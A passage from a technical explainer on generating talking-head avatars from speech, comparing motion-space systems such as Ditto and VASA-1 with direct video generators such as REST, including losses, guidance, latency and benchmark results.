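The codes z₁ and z₂ describe the movement in two frames of the same person, and ξ is the highest similarity between them that incurs no loss. The frames show different movements, so if the codes are very similar, they probably both describe the person's identity. With a cosine similarity of 0.7 and ξ set to 0.2, the loss is 0.5. Leakage can also be helpful, so the researchers stored facial details from training in a separate memory. The renderer can retrieve suitable details from it when a portrait has to show an extreme expression.

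Identity leakage still matters when the movement is generated from sound. Li and colleagues found that Ditto's motion space retained some identity information, so the same offsets can suit one face better than another. They also give the motion generator the portrait's canonical keypoints so that it can adapt the movement to the shape of the face.

Some newer systems return to a parametric face model, a standard three-dimensional face that a program adjusts with separate sets of numbers. *CatPortrait* (2026) and *Loki* (2026) both use one called FLAME. In simplified form, it calculates the surface of a face as:

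surface = average face + B₁β + B₂ψ

The numbers in β set the person's face shape, and those in ψ set the expression. B₁ and B₂ are fixed lists of how each number moves the face's surface, and other numbers turn the head and jaw. *Loki* passes only the driver's expression and pose to its image generator, and takes identity from the portrait separately. The face model already uses different numbers for identity and expression, so training needs no loss to separate them. But software must still estimate these numbers from a picture, and it could mistake naturally full lips for a slight pout.

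*ExpPortrait* (2026) reports that systems using learned motion features, including LivePortrait, still often mix expression with identity and control the head imprecisely.

### What the motion space leaves out

Ditto's 265 numbers describe only the head, so the lecturer can nod at a slide but can't point to it. The rest of the body stays as it was in the photograph, apart from small changes near the neck. Guo and colleagues report that LivePortrait's output can jitter when the driver moves their shoulders a lot, and that it works poorly when the driver's head pose is very different from that of the person in the photograph.

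VASA-1 covers the body only down to the torso and doesn't model the separate movement of hair or clothing. A face code doesn't contain information about earlier movement or the weight of the hair, both of which are needed to show long hair swinging and settling after a quick turn. Fine detail can also seem stuck in place while the face moves beneath it. Wang and colleagues' keypoint system failed when something covered a large part of the face.

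A larger motion space can include the body. *IM-Animation* (2026) compresses a whole character's movement in each frame into a short list of tokens, and can transfer it between people of different builds. Its developers acknowledge that the facial expressions may still carry some of the original person's identity. Models that generate video directly, without a separate motion space, can also move hands, hair and clothes, but their repeated steps take more compute and they lack the single number for the jaw.

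## How diffusion generates facial movement from speech

To animate the lecturer's photograph from a sound track, the software has to invent the movement that a driving video would supply. The speech determines part of that movement, because lips have to meet for a "p" and round for an "oo". *Speech2Lip* (2023) removed the head movement from videos of a person talking and found that only limited areas of the face, mostly around the lips, moved closely with the speech. A speaker can say the same sentence with raised or level brows, with or without a nod, and can blink on almost any word.

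### Why a single best prediction looks stiff

Many early systems learned to predict a single facial movement for each sound track, the one with the smallest average squared error. Suppose that in one out of ten recordings of a sentence, the speaker blinks on a particular word. If 0 means open eyes and 1 means closed, the best single prediction is 0.1. The generated face would hold its eyelids a tenth closed on that word and never blink, with an average squared error of 0.09. A model that blinks at random one time in ten produces blinks that look like a person's, but it has twice the error, 0.18, because its blinks usually don't coincide with the recorded ones.

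*GeneFace++* (2023) traces the over-smoothed lips of early systems to this kind of training. *Audio-Driven Talking Face Generation with Diverse yet Realistic Facial Animations* (2023) gives the same explanation for faces whose expression hardly varies.

The effect is largest for movements that are hardest to predict from the sound. In *No Distillation Needed*, Han, Markovic and colleagues (2026) measured how much generated faces move during an utterance. MemoryTalker, which always generates the same movement for a given soundtrack, produced 22 per cent of the variance seen in real expressions and only 8 per cent of that in real head pose. For DiffPoseTalk, a diffusion system, the figures were 76 and 54 per cent. Their lip-sync scores were much closer, at 0.53 and 0.58. Averaging would produce this pattern, though the two systems also differ in other ways.

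Diffusion avoids the average, as described earlier, by settling on one of the possible performances.

### From sound to a sequence of movements

Ditto and VASA-1 follow nearly the same procedure. First, a pretrained network (HuBERT in Ditto, Wav2Vec2 in VASA-1) turns the sound into features. Both networks learned the structure of speech from untranscribed recordings by inferring hidden stretches from the sound around them. The program then aligns the features with the video so that each frame has its own description of the sound.

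For training, a motion extractor turns each frame of a real video into Ditto's 265 numbers. A training clip has 80 frames, or 3.2 seconds, so the clean motion sequence m₀ contains 21,200 numbers. Training then uses the diffusion loss given earlier, with a transformer T that predicts the clean sequence from a version mₜ at noise level t and a set of conditions C, which includes the sound features:

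L_d = average of ‖m₀ − T(mₜ, C, t)‖²

The transformer processes all the frames together, so it can produce a nod that spans several words. But this loss scores each frame on its own, and a sequence can be close to the real one in every frame and still shake. Li and colleagues therefore also compare the velocity v, which is the change from one frame to the next, and the acceleration a, which is the change in velocity:

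L_t = ‖v̂ − v‖² + ‖â − a‖²

The hats mark the predicted values. Suppose the real jaw opens steadily over three frames, and two predictions each miss it by 0.1 in every frame:

| | Jaw opening in frames 1, 2 and 3 | Position error | Velocity error | Acceleration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real movement | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | – | – | – |
| Smooth prediction | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Jerky prediction | 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

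The first loss is the same for the smooth and jerky predictions. With the extra terms, the smooth prediction has a total error of 0.03 and the jerky one 0.27. Ditto's final term, L_ini, penalises any gap between the first generated frame and the intended starting position. The full loss is L_d + L_t + L_ini. VASA-1 uses only L_d.

During generation, the program denoises a whole window of frames together. Using fewer denoising steps saves time but can reduce movement. When Xu and colleagues cut VASA-1's steps from 50 to 10, its head movement score fell by 23 per cent, while its Sync-C, a neural network's score for how well the mouth fits the sound, rose from 7.96 to 8.29. Both changes would be expected if ten steps left the head closer to the average. Ditto also works with ten steps, and its Sync-C barely changed, but its developers did not measure the amount of head movement, so their tests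 could have missed a similar loss.

The lecturer's one-minute video is much longer than one window, and if the windows were generated independently, a nod could stop halfway and the head could jump. Ditto generates overlapping windows and blends them, giving each frame more weight the closer it is to the middle of its window. If a frame's jaw position is 0.4 in one window, with a weight of 0.25, and 0.6 in the next, with a weight of 0.75, the blended position is 0.55. VASA-1 instead conditions each window on the last few frames of the previous window and their audio.

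### What the generator receives besides sound

Each further condition supplies something that the sound leaves open:

| Condition | Ditto | VASA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | One label for the whole clip | An offset from the emotion in the voice |
| Eyes | How open they are and where the pupils sit | Main direction of gaze |
| Face shape | The portrait's canonical keypoints | None |
| Distance from the camera | None | One number |
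| Previous motion | One frame | The last few frames and their sound |

Ditto's emotion labels come from a network that classifies the facial expressions in the training videos, and the user can choose a different label when generating a video. VASA-1 mostly infers the emotion from the voice. Its offset strengthens or moderately shifts that emotion, but Xu and colleagues did not design it to put a sad face on a happy recording. If the lecturer's cloned voice sounds cheerful about a famine, the face will probably look cheerful too, and the user will need to correct the voice first.

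Blinks and gaze depend only weakly on sound, so Ditto receives the state of the eyes in every frame during training. A new video has no such record, so Ditto uses the state of the eyes in the photograph throughout. With this fixed value, the gaze swung with the head, so Ditto needs the gaze correction described earlier. To derive it, Li and colleagues filmed an actor turning their head in many directions while looking into the camera and keeping their expression still. Any change in the expression offsets then came from the eyes, and they used regression to relate those changes to the angle of the head.

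VASA-1 has no counterpart to the canonical keypoints, which Ditto uses to fit the movement to the portrait's face.

Ditto joins the previous motion to the noise at the input, while the other conditions enter through attention. The previous motion comes from the frame just before the clip in training, and from the photograph in generation. The program can also use it to steer the head back to a chosen position from time to time, so that small errors don't build up in a long video. VASA-1's first window has nothing before it, so Xu and colleagues blanked the previous motion in half of the training examples.

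An avatar in a conversation also has to appear to listen. *EmbodiedHead* (Zhang, Shen and Li, 2026) labels every frame as speaking or listening, which stops the mouth from moving when someone else talks. *Avatar Forcing* (2026) adds signals from the user as a condition, so the avatar can react to them.

### A separate strength for each condition

Ordinary guidance strengthens all the conditions together. VASA-1 gives each condition c its own strength λ_c, so a user can make the lips follow the sound more closely without also exaggerating the gaze:

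guided prediction = (1 + sum of all λ_c) · H(all conditions) − sum of λ_c · H(all conditions except c)

Here H is the transformer's prediction. For each condition, the formula adds λ_c times the difference that condition makes to the prediction. Suppose the transformer predicts a jaw opening of 0.6 with all the conditions, 0.4 without the sound and 0.6 without the gaze direction. VASA-1 normally uses a strength of 0.5 for sound and 1 for gaze, which gives 2.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.6 = 0.7. The sound term adds 0.1 to the jaw opening, and the gaze term adds nothing.

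Each guided condition requires one more run of the transformer, so guiding two takes three runs per step. To make guidance possible, Xu and colleagues blanked each condition, except the previous motion and its audio, in 10 per cent of the training examples.

They varied the strength for sound on 32 one-minute clips, many of them from lectures and online coaching, with the gaze strength held at 1:

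| Strength for sound | Sync-C | Head movement | Fit between head movement and speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.13 | 0.290 | 0.421 |
| 0.5 | 7.96 | 0.316 | 0.465 |
| 1 | 8.22 | 0.342 | 0.474 |
| 2 | 8.30 | 0.395 | 0.455 |

The first half-point of audio guidance produced most of the gain in lip sync and was enough to raise the score above the real videos' 7.19. Stronger guidance made the mouth open too far on forceful sounds and the head jitter in fast speech. Gaze guidance had a smaller effect. Without audio guidance, raising the gaze strength from 0 to 2 cut the average error in gaze direction from 5.7 to 5.1 degrees.

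### How much video the generators learn from

Li and colleagues trained Ditto on about 50 hours of broadcast video showing 330 people. They also used a mirrored copy of the footage, because people in such videos face one way more often than the other, which could make the generated heads drift to that side.

VASA-1 used far more, about 500,000 clips of two to ten seconds each, or between roughly 280 and 1,400 hours in total. The clips came from VoxCeleb2, a public collection of talking-face videos of about 6,000 people, and from Microsoft's own collection of about 3,500 people.

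Xu and colleagues also trained a version on a tenth of the clips. On VoxCeleb2 videos, its lip-sync score (Sync-C) was 8.82, against 8.84 for the full version, but its head-movement score fell from 0.304 to 0.229. A model can therefore learn to match lips to speech from a fairly small collection of clips, but it needs many more to learn varied head movement.

### Removing parts of Ditto

Li and colleagues trained versions of Ditto without some of its parts and tested them on nine videos. The video distance in this table measures how much the generated videos differ from real ones, so lower is better. Face similarity measures how closely the generated face matches the real person's.

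| Version | Sync-C | Video distance | Face similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 8.069 | 219 | 0.864 |
| Without identity keypoints | 6.932 | 262 | 0.849 |
| Without emotion labels | 6.310 | 324 | 0.792 |
| Without adaptive loss weights | 0.289 | 589 | 0.844 |

Without the keypoints, the generator has no information about the shape of the face it will move, so an offset that closes one person's lips may leave another's slightly open. The emotion labels spare it from having to infer the whole expression from the sound. Without these labels, the expressions were exaggerated and changed abruptly, which also made the faces look less like the person.

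The most dramatic change is in the last row, where the face almost stopped moving. Ditto's 265 numbers describe lips, eyes, expression and head pose, which differ in how far they move and how closely they follow the sound. If every number counts equally, head pose can dominate the training loss, because the head angles take up 198 of the numbers and all the expression offsets only 63. The offsets are also small. An error of 0.1 in a lip position adds 0.01 to the squared loss, while an error of 1 in a head-angle score adds 1. Training can then lower the loss much more by improving the head pose than by moving the lips away from their average position.

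That arithmetic is a likely reason for what Li and colleagues saw, which was that pose and expression learned at very different rates and the model failed to connect the sound with the face. Their remedy puts the numbers into groups by the part of the face they control and changes the weight of each group as training goes on. After each pass through the data, the program computes the change d in each group's average loss and turns the changes into shares:

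share of group k = exp(d_k) ÷ sum of exp(d) over all groups

If the lip loss has fallen from 0.50 to 0.48 and the head-pose loss from 0.80 to 0.50, the changes are −0.02 and −0.30. In the next pass, the lip loss gets a 0.57 share of the weight and the head-pose loss gets 0.43, because the lips have improved less.

A nearly motionless face scored 0.844 for similarity because even a still picture resembles the lecturer. Tests of identity and picture quality can therefore miss the lack of movement completely.

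Ditto's lip-sync scores are probably a little too high, because Li and colleagues used a lip-sync score on a separate set of videos to choose which version of the model to keep. They did this because the training loss was a poor guide to video quality. They asked ten people to compare Ditto with three other systems. Ditto won 84 per cent of its comparisons for visual quality and 81 per cent for lip sync, but only 49 per cent for natural expressions and head movement, behind Hallo2 and EchoMimic. Li and colleagues suspect that the motion space loses some quick, fine movements. *Real-Time Generation of Streamable Talking Portrait Video with Reference-Guided Deep Compression VAEs* (2026) makes a similar criticism of VASA-1.

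### Letting the conditions affect each other

In Ditto, information flows only from the conditions to the movement, so the features for a "b" are the same whoever's face has to make it. *MoDA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why such systems struggle when the voice, the face and the emotion don't match.

MoDA, from the Chinese company Alibaba, processes movement, sound, emotion and identity in four parallel streams of features. In each transformer block, every stream can draw on all the others, so the sound features can change to suit the face. Keeping four sets of weights throughout would take 904 million parameters, so MoDA has four streams only in its first three blocks. The next six blocks merge sound, emotion and identity, and the last twelve treat everything as one stream. This reduces the model to 370 million parameters and improves the results.

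The model uses flow matching instead of diffusion and takes ten steps. It generates 70 numbers per frame because it stores each head angle as a single number.

A version built to test the design let information flow only from the conditions to the movement. On celebrity videos from the CelebV-HQ collection, its Sync-C was 5.33, against 5.88 for the full model. It also failed to close the mouth of one portrait. Changing the sound track didn't fix this, but using the same sound track with a different portrait did, so the fault lay in fitting the sound to that particular face.

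MoDA also has an optional extra loss from a network that judges whether movement and sound match. Training applies it only when the mismatch is already below a set limit, so that the model first learns varied movement. Li, Li and colleagues tested both versions on 50 clips each from CelebV-HQ and from HDTF, a set of high-quality talking-face videos:

| System | Sync-C, HDTF | Video distance, HDTF | Sync-C, CelebV-HQ | Video distance, CelebV-HQ |
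|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real video | 7.27 | – | 5.84 | – |
| Ditto | 6.10 | 243 | 4.68 | 303 |
| MoDA | 7.37 | 175 | 5.88 | 205 |
| MoDA with the extra loss | 8.18 | 191 | 6.55 | 205 |

The extra loss improved lip sync on both datasets, but on HDTF it made the videos as a whole less like real ones. Ditto kept the face more similar to the photograph than MoDA did, scoring 0.943 on HDTF compared with MoDA's 0.927. The researchers attribute this to Ditto's more restrained movement, and real video scored only 0.860.

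Ditto's developers reported a Sync-C of 8.94 on a different selection of HDTF videos. Another team, whose system appears below, measured 5.23 for Ditto. Because results for the same model can differ this much between tests, a system's lead in its own developers' comparison is only moderate evidence that it is better.

### Emotion as a part of the motion space

A sad person's lips move differently from a happy person's, even when they say the same word. In *Emotion-Conditioned Motion Sub-spaces with Flow Matching*, Wang, Xin and colleagues (2026) criticise systems that generate lip movement and expression separately, because this loses the connection between the two. Their system represents each movement as a combination of basic patterns. For each of seven emotions, including neutral, it learns which combinations go with that emotion. The movements these combinations can produce form the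 emotion's sub-space.

To change the emotion of a movement w, the program removes the part that lies in the old emotion's sub-space and adds the part that lies in the new one's:

new w = w − P_old w + P_new w

Each P is a projection, which keeps only the part of a movement that lies inside a sub-space. Suppose a movement consists of a jaw opening of 0.6, lip corners that turn down by 0.3 and cheeks that rise by 0.1. If the sub-space for sadness contained only the lip corners and the one for happiness only the cheeks, the result would be a jaw opening of 0.6, level lip corners and cheeks that rise by 0.2. The expression changes, but the jaw still moves to match the words. In this simple case, the formula can only amplify existing cheek movement. But the learned patterns each combine several movements, and the generator also receives the target emotion as an input.

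Wang, Xin and colleagues learned the patterns from 320,000 clips. They then learned the sub-spaces from MEAD, a collection in which the same people say the same sentences with different emotions, and trained a flow-matching transformer that takes ten steps. Its first layers receive only the sound, and later layers mix in increasing amounts of the emotion and a reference movement. When every layer received all three inputs, Sync-C dropped from 7.52 to 4.34, probably because the emotion disturbed the timing of the speech sounds.

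They used a classifier to test whether generated videos of people outside the training data showed the intended emotion. On MEAD, it recognised the emotion in 82.1 per cent of the videos, compared with 77.8 per cent for Sonic, the best of seven other systems, and 95.0 per cent for real videos. On RAVDESS, another collection of emotional speech, the figures were 62.5 per cent for the new system, 45.0 for the best other system and 82.5 for real videos. Without the sub-spaces, accuracy on MEAD fell to 64.1 per cent, and with patterns picked at random it fell to 45.0.

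Fifty viewers identified the intended emotion in 92.5 per cent of the system's videos, against 79.0 per cent for the next best system. It generates about 75 frames a second on a consumer graphics card, three times as many as video at 25 frames a second needs. It was trained only on English speech and mostly on faces that look straight ahead. Recordings made to show clear emotions are also an easier test than a lecture, where a speaker may be mildly amused or slightly impatient.

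### Generating movement in one step

*Talk Like You* (2026) describes a system that uses single-step flow matching. It also conditions the movement on a person's speaking habits, such as how wide they open their mouth for "bus" or how far they purse their lips for "food". The user can take these habits from a reference video or from one of 380 people in the training data. The transformer predicts the clean movement because predicting the velocity from noise to data made the results jitter.

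On HDTF, the system had a Sync-C of 8.73, against 5.23 for Ditto, and scored 71 for the variety of its lip movements, against 34. However, the researchers gave their system different speaking habits when they measured variety. A model trained on squared error that makes a single prediction from pure noise should produce something close to the average for the sound and habits it receives. The variety score also covers only the lips, so it doesn't show whether blinks and nods vary from one run to the next.

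Han and colleagues avoid averaged movement in another way. Their system, FaceGAN, generates expression and head pose in a single pass and is trained without squared error on either. After a short warm-up, two other networks assess the movement, one for whether it fits the sound and the other for whether it looks real. A blurred average would fail the second check. The training also rewards FaceGAN for producing different results from different noise. Without this reward, variety fell by 91 per cent.

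Single-pass models that work through a video in order have a further problem. Natural head movement is smooth, but fresh noise in every frame makes it shake. Han and colleagues prove a limit for any generator that uses only present and past noise. If it reduces the power of the fast movements to at most a fraction ε of the peak, over a share δ of the frequency range, then the unpredictable part of each new frame is at most:

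ε^δ

With ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.9, the limit is about 0.00025, so a head that moves smoothly can have almost no spontaneity. FaceGAN avoids this limit by first smoothing the noise, partly with noise for future frames. This causes no delay because the program generates the noise itself and can do so in advance.

FaceGAN's movements varied 96 per cent as much as real ones in expression and 99 per cent as much in head pose, measured by variance. In a study with 19 viewers, it won 52 per cent of comparisons with DiffPoseTalk for both lip sync and naturalness, which is no clear difference. DiffPoseTalk runs its network 500 times, and this repeated denoising may be unnecessary for such a small description of movement. However, Han and colleagues did not compare FaceGAN with Ditto, VASA-1 or MoDA.

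## How avatars run live, and the alternative of generating video directly

An avatar that answers students live has to generate video at least as fast as it plays and start soon after the question ends. The real-time factor, which is processing time divided by output length, measures throughput and must stay below 1. The first-frame delay is the time from the arrival of the sound to the first picture.

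A system can generate facial movement faster than real time and still be slow to start. Han and colleagues timed ARTalk, which generates movement in four-second blocks, on an H200 graphics processor. It made 30 seconds of movement in 0.3 seconds, a real-time factor of 0.01, but its first frame came after 4.20 seconds because it needs a whole block of speech before it can start. Their own system, FaceGAN, took 2.4 seconds to make the same amount of movement but delivered its first frame after 83 milliseconds. These timings leave out encoding the sound and drawing the face.

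### A delay budget for one answer

Suppose a student asks the lecturer's avatar a question. A language model writes the reply, a voice model speaks it and a talking-head system animates the face. If each stage finished the whole answer before passing it on, the student would have to wait for all three, so live systems pass on small pieces. In this budget the times for text and voice are assumptions, and the last is Ditto's measured delay:

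| Stage | First piece of output | Time | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | A few words of the reply | 500 ms | 500 ms |
| Voice model | 0.4 seconds of speech | 150 ms | 650 ms |
| Ditto | One frame | 385 ms | 1,035 ms |

The software has to hold back the sound until the first frame is ready, or the voice would start before the lips move. The face therefore adds 385 milliseconds to the delay of a voice-only assistant. Sending the video over a network adds more, and so does waiting to be sure that the student has finished speaking.

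The delay also depends on where the sound comes from. The 4.20 seconds for ARTalk applies when speech arrives at speaking pace, as from a microphone. A voice model with a real-time factor of 0.2 would generate the same stretch of speech in about 0.8 seconds, so ARTalk could start about 0.9 seconds after the voice model did. Long blocks therefore delay the animation of a live speaker much more than that of generated replies.

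The stages may also have to share hardware. Ditto has a real-time factor of 0.895 when it runs live. If it alternated with that voice model on one processor, the combined factor would be 1.095, and the avatar would fall almost six seconds behind for every minute of speech.

### How Ditto keeps up with playback

Li and colleagues ran Ditto on one A100 graphics processor. With 50 denoising steps, its real-time factor was 2.121, so the lecturer's one-minute video would take 127 seconds to generate. To avoid stalling, playback would have to start 67 seconds after generation began. With ten steps, the factor fell to 0.635, or 38 seconds for the same video. Hallo2, which denoises images instead of movement, had a factor of 56.8 in the same test and would need almost an hour for that video.

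Those figures are for making a complete video file. When Ditto streams its output, the factor rises to 0.895, mainly because the windows of movement have to overlap more. If each window has 80 frames and shares ten with the next, each run of the motion generator adds 70 new frames, and a minute of video takes 22 runs. A live system can't wait until it has sound for 70 new frames. If it runs again after every five, the other 75 frames repeat earlier work, and the same minute takes nearly 300 runs. Adding fewer new frames per run makes the first frame appear sooner but wastes more computing.

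Ditto's timings for its separate parts suggest advances of about this size:

| Part | Time per run | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|
| Sound features | 23 ms | 0.115 |
| Motion generator | 62 ms | 0.310 |
| Renderer | 15 ms | 0.375 |

Each run produces 200 milliseconds of new video (62 milliseconds divided by 0.310), or five frames. The renderer draws one frame at a time and now takes more of the total time than the motion generator. Reducing the motion generator's time to zero would cut the processing time during streaming by only about a third.

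Caching, or storing results for reuse, saves further work. Ditto extracts the portrait's appearance features once, before the conversation starts. It also uses a cache to process sound in units of only 0.4 seconds, which are difficult for a network trained on long recordings. In a transformer, each position supplies a key, which other positions use to calculate their attention weights, and a value, which is the information they mix in. Ditto stores the keys and values from a fixed sample of speech and places them before each new unit. The sample is unrelated to the conversation, but it provides the kind of earlier context that the network had in training. An ordinary processor can then handle the sound, which leaves the graphics processor free for the face.

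The 385-millisecond delay is shorter than one unit of sound, so it probably doesn't include the time for that unit to arrive. This makes little difference with generated speech, but with a live speaker, waiting for it would add as much as 0.4 seconds. Animating the head within a 1920 by 1080 picture of the whole body takes only slightly longer, 392 milliseconds, because the only extra step is pasting the head back into the photograph.

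### One pass instead of repeated denoising

FaceGAN, from October 2026, turns smoothed noise into movement in a single pass. Two network layers do the smoothing, and each uses 64 frames of noise before and after the current one. Six more layers combine the smoothed noise with the speech. They can use past sound and one frame, or 40 milliseconds, of future sound, which helps the lips move into position for the next sound. Its 83-millisecond delay consists of 40 milliseconds to collect a frame of sound, 40 for the frame after it and about three for computing.

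To test the smoothing, Han and colleagues trained a version that could use only past noise, over the same total number of frames. Lip sync did not get worse, but variety between runs fell by 14 per cent for expression and 22 per cent for head pose.

The short pass lets one processor serve many people. With 4,096 avatars running at once on an H200, the delay per frame rose only from 43 to 62 milliseconds, and the movement still kept up with playback.

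Viewers noticed little loss of quality. In 684 comparisons with four other systems, they preferred FaceGAN's lip sync 50.5 per cent of the time and its naturalness 57.1 per cent. However, DiffPoseTalk, which denoises in 500 steps, matched the statistics of real expressions slightly better, with a distance of 11.4 against FaceGAN's 12.1.

FaceGAN's bigger limitation is control. Its only inputs are speech and noise, so users can't set an emotion or gaze direction, or use guidance to strengthen one condition, as they can with VASA-1. It also has no information about how a particular person moves. It scored 0.154 for similarity to the real person's movement, while a rival, Fallingwater, scored 0.705 when it was also given the person's style. A single-pass generator could probably accept such inputs too, but Han and colleagues have not shown this.

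Methods related to diffusion also need much less computation than they did. EmbodiedHead uses flow matching with four steps, and Zhang and colleagues found that one step did almost as well. The error in lip position was 5.80 with one step, 5.76 with four and 6.18 with 25. On an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, EmbodiedHead's motion generator makes over 900 frames a second, but the full system with its renderer makes 59. Each frame therefore takes about 17 milliseconds, and generating the movement takes roughly one of them. For a single avatar, going from four steps to one would save less than a millisecond per frame. The saving matters more to a company that runs thousands of avatars.

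### Generating compressed video

In some systems, a diffusion model generates compressed frames directly, without a motion space, and a decoder turns them into pixels. The same process therefore produces the face, hair, shoulders and background. This used to be much slower than real time. On an A100, Sonic's diffusion network took 84 seconds to make a 4.84-second clip, and FantasyTalking's took 896 seconds.

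*READ* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) cut the time for such a clip to 4.42 seconds. Its encoder reduces each block of 32 by 32 pixels over eight frames from 24,576 colour values to 128 numbers, a factor of 192. This shrinks the clip's 121 frames from 95 million values to about 524,000, which is still 16 times as many numbers as Ditto would use for the movement in those frames.

Compressing video over time makes lip sync harder. One block covers about a third of a second, during which a person may make several speech sounds, so sound features calculated frame by frame no longer line up with the compressed video. READ therefore compresses the sound by the same factor of eight, using a second encoder that first learns to compress and rebuild speech features. Without that encoder, the lip-sync score (Sync-C) fell from 8.66 to 2.09.

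READ takes eight denoising steps and makes long videos in clips. Each new clip begins with the last compressed frame of the previous one, which has slightly less noise and so guides the movement that follows. Quality held up well over the lengths tested, with a Sync-C of 8.66 at five seconds and 8.68 at 41. However, READ runs each denoising step on every clip before starting the next step. The opening stays noisy until the last step, so the viewer can't start watching while READ generates the rest.

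*REST* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order. It completes all eight steps for one chunk of 24 frames, just under a second of video, before starting the next. This requires causal attention, in which a chunk can use earlier video but not later video, which doesn't exist yet. REST stores the keys and values of the portrait and the preceding chunk and discards those of older chunks, so each chunk takes the same amount of computation however long the video becomes.

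REST took 4.416 seconds to denoise a 4.84-second clip on an A100, a real-time factor of 0.91. The clip contains five chunks, so each takes almost 0.9 seconds to denoise. The first frame can't appear sooner than that, and decoding adds to the delay.

### Drift and distillation

Each chunk continues from video the model has generated, so small errors can build up until the face blurs or changes colour. This is called drift. The stored portrait counters drift by giving every chunk the same reference. When Wang and colleagues removed the portrait from REST, lip sync stayed the same, but the distance from real video rose from 220 to 295, the colours degraded and the eyes lost detail. When they removed the preceding chunk instead, the head jumped between chunks and Sync-C fell from 8.34 to 6.91.

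REST also relies on distillation, which trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output of another, the teacher. The teacher processes a whole clip at once and can use later frames to keep the movement consistent. The student has only the current chunk and the stored information. One loss rewards it for matching the teacher's output at the same moment more closely than the teacher's output at other moments. Another compares how the two outputs v change from frame to frame:

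Δ²vᵢ = vᵢ₊₁ − 2vᵢ + vᵢ₋₁

L = average of (Δ²v of the student − Δ²v of the teacher)²

Suppose the student's output is too high by 0.1 in three successive frames. The errors combine to 0.1 − 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0, so this loss is zero. If the errors are 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1, they combine to 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4, and the loss is 0.16. That is 16 times the ordinary squared error of 0.01, so training strongly discourages shaking. The other losses correct steady errors.

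Distillation raised Sync-C from 7.97 to 8.34, and in an example with a drawn portrait it stopped the eyes and lips from gradually deforming. But the quantitative tests of the cache used videos shorter than five seconds, so they provide little evidence about drift over an hour-long lecture, which would take 3,750 chunks.

*TalkingMachines* (Low and Wang, 2025) also uses distillation to reduce the number of steps. It starts from Wan 2.1, a general video generator, and adds speech as an input, which brings the model to 18 billion parameters. The teacher takes 12 steps and runs twice at each for guidance, for a total of 24 runs, while the student needs two. Training only requires the student's videos, taken together, to have the same statistical distribution as the teacher's, so the student doesn't have to copy the teacher's result for each random start. As in REST, each chunk draws on the previous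 chunk and on the first one, which contains the original picture.

With a model this large, decoding also holds up the stream. On one processor, decoding a chunk and moving it out of the graphics memory took about 30 per cent of the total time. Low and Wang gave decoding its own processor, which handles one chunk while the others denoise the next. They measured how quality varied with the number of H100 processors:

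| Compressed frames per chunk | Steps | Processors for denoising | Processors for decoding | Video distance | Sync-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 208 | 6.28 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 235 | 6.13 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 215 | 5.89 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 238 | 5.83 |

The least demanding version uses two processors instead of five, with a moderate loss of quality. Training took more than 3,300 processor-days on H100s, compared with about 400 processor-hours on A100s for REST, which also started from an existing video generator. Low and Wang state that their model can stream indefinitely without accumulating errors, but they give no scores comparing short videos with long ones.

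### Avatars that listen

Many systems for listening avatars learn from recorded conversations with a separate audio track for each speaker, and generate a whole window of the avatar's movement from both tracks. In a live conversation, the human speaker's audio for the coming window doesn't exist yet.

EmbodiedHead avoids this problem by using one sound track and labelling each frame +1 for speaking or −1 for listening. The program fills each 100-frame window first with any remaining avatar speech, then with the latest sound from the microphone. If the avatar has 60 frames of an answer left, the window holds those 60 frames, labelled +1, and 40 frames of the student's sound, labelled −1. Because the avatar's speech takes priority, other software would have to clear the remaining speech when a student interrupts.

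Without the labels, the model had to infer from the sound alone whether the avatar was speaking, and it sometimes opened the mouth while listening. Adding them throughout the network cut the error in mouth opening from 2.43 to 1.99. Twenty-two people compared EmbodiedHead with three systems built for two-way conversation and preferred it in 69 to 92 per cent of comparisons, depending on the system and the question. Two of those systems matched the rhythm of head movement slightly better, probably because they also use information about the other person's facial movements. EmbodiedHead receives only sound, so it can't respond to a silent smile.

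*Avatar Forcing* uses signals from the user as they arrive, and the avatar reacts after about 500 milliseconds. TalkingMachines has a simpler listening mode, which replaces the sound with a fixed code for silence. This keeps the character's mouth from following someone else's speech, but the character can't react to what that person says.

### Comparing the two designs

| | Motion space and renderer | Compressed video |
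|---|---|---|
| Speed | Ditto: 0.895 on an A100 for the whole system, first frame after 385 ms | REST: 0.91 on an A100 for denoising alone, first frame after at least 0.9 s |
| Range of movement | Mostly the head and face | Anything in the picture |
| Control | Separate numbers for jaw, eyes and head pose | Mainly the picture, sound and a text prompt |
| Stability | Every frame starts from the original portrait | Errors can pass from one chunk to the next |

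The motion-space design is probably still faster, although Wang and colleagues report the opposite. In their test on an A100, Ditto took 17.97 seconds to make a 4.84-second clip, about four times as long as REST. Based on Li and colleagues' own measurement, Ditto should take 3.1 seconds, including rendering. Even with 50 steps it should take only about 10 seconds, so Wang and colleagues may have tested a version without Ditto's speed improvements. They also list Ditto as unable to stream, which Li and colleagues' measurements contradict.

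Direct generation allows a wider range of movement. Low and Wang point out that renderers like VASA-1's rely on warping designed for faces, which makes them hard to extend to whole bodies or cartoon characters. REST also scores better than Ditto on measured quality, with a video distance of 220 against 400 on the HDTF collection and a Sync-C of 8.3 against 5.5. But REST was trained partly on other HDTF videos, while Ditto was trained on broadcast footage, so the gap may be smaller on unfamiliar material. REST also blurs fast head movements and sometimes draws unclear teeth, partly because of its heavy compression.

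REST and TalkingMachines have no equivalent of Ditto's jaw value, so a developer who wants to correct a mouth that opens too wide has to change the inputs or generate the passage again. Ditto is also less prone to visual drift, because an error in the skin texture of one frame has no effect on the next. The head's movement can still drift, but the program can steer it back to a chosen position. These advantages make a motion space a good choice for a lecturer who talks to the camera for an hour, though one who has to pick up an object and turn it over needs direct video generation.

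## How quality is measured and what still goes wrong

Developers compare systems mostly with automatic scores, which are easy to compute for thousands of clips. Each score measures one aspect of a recording, so a system can do well on it and still produce faults a viewer notices at once.

### Scores for speech

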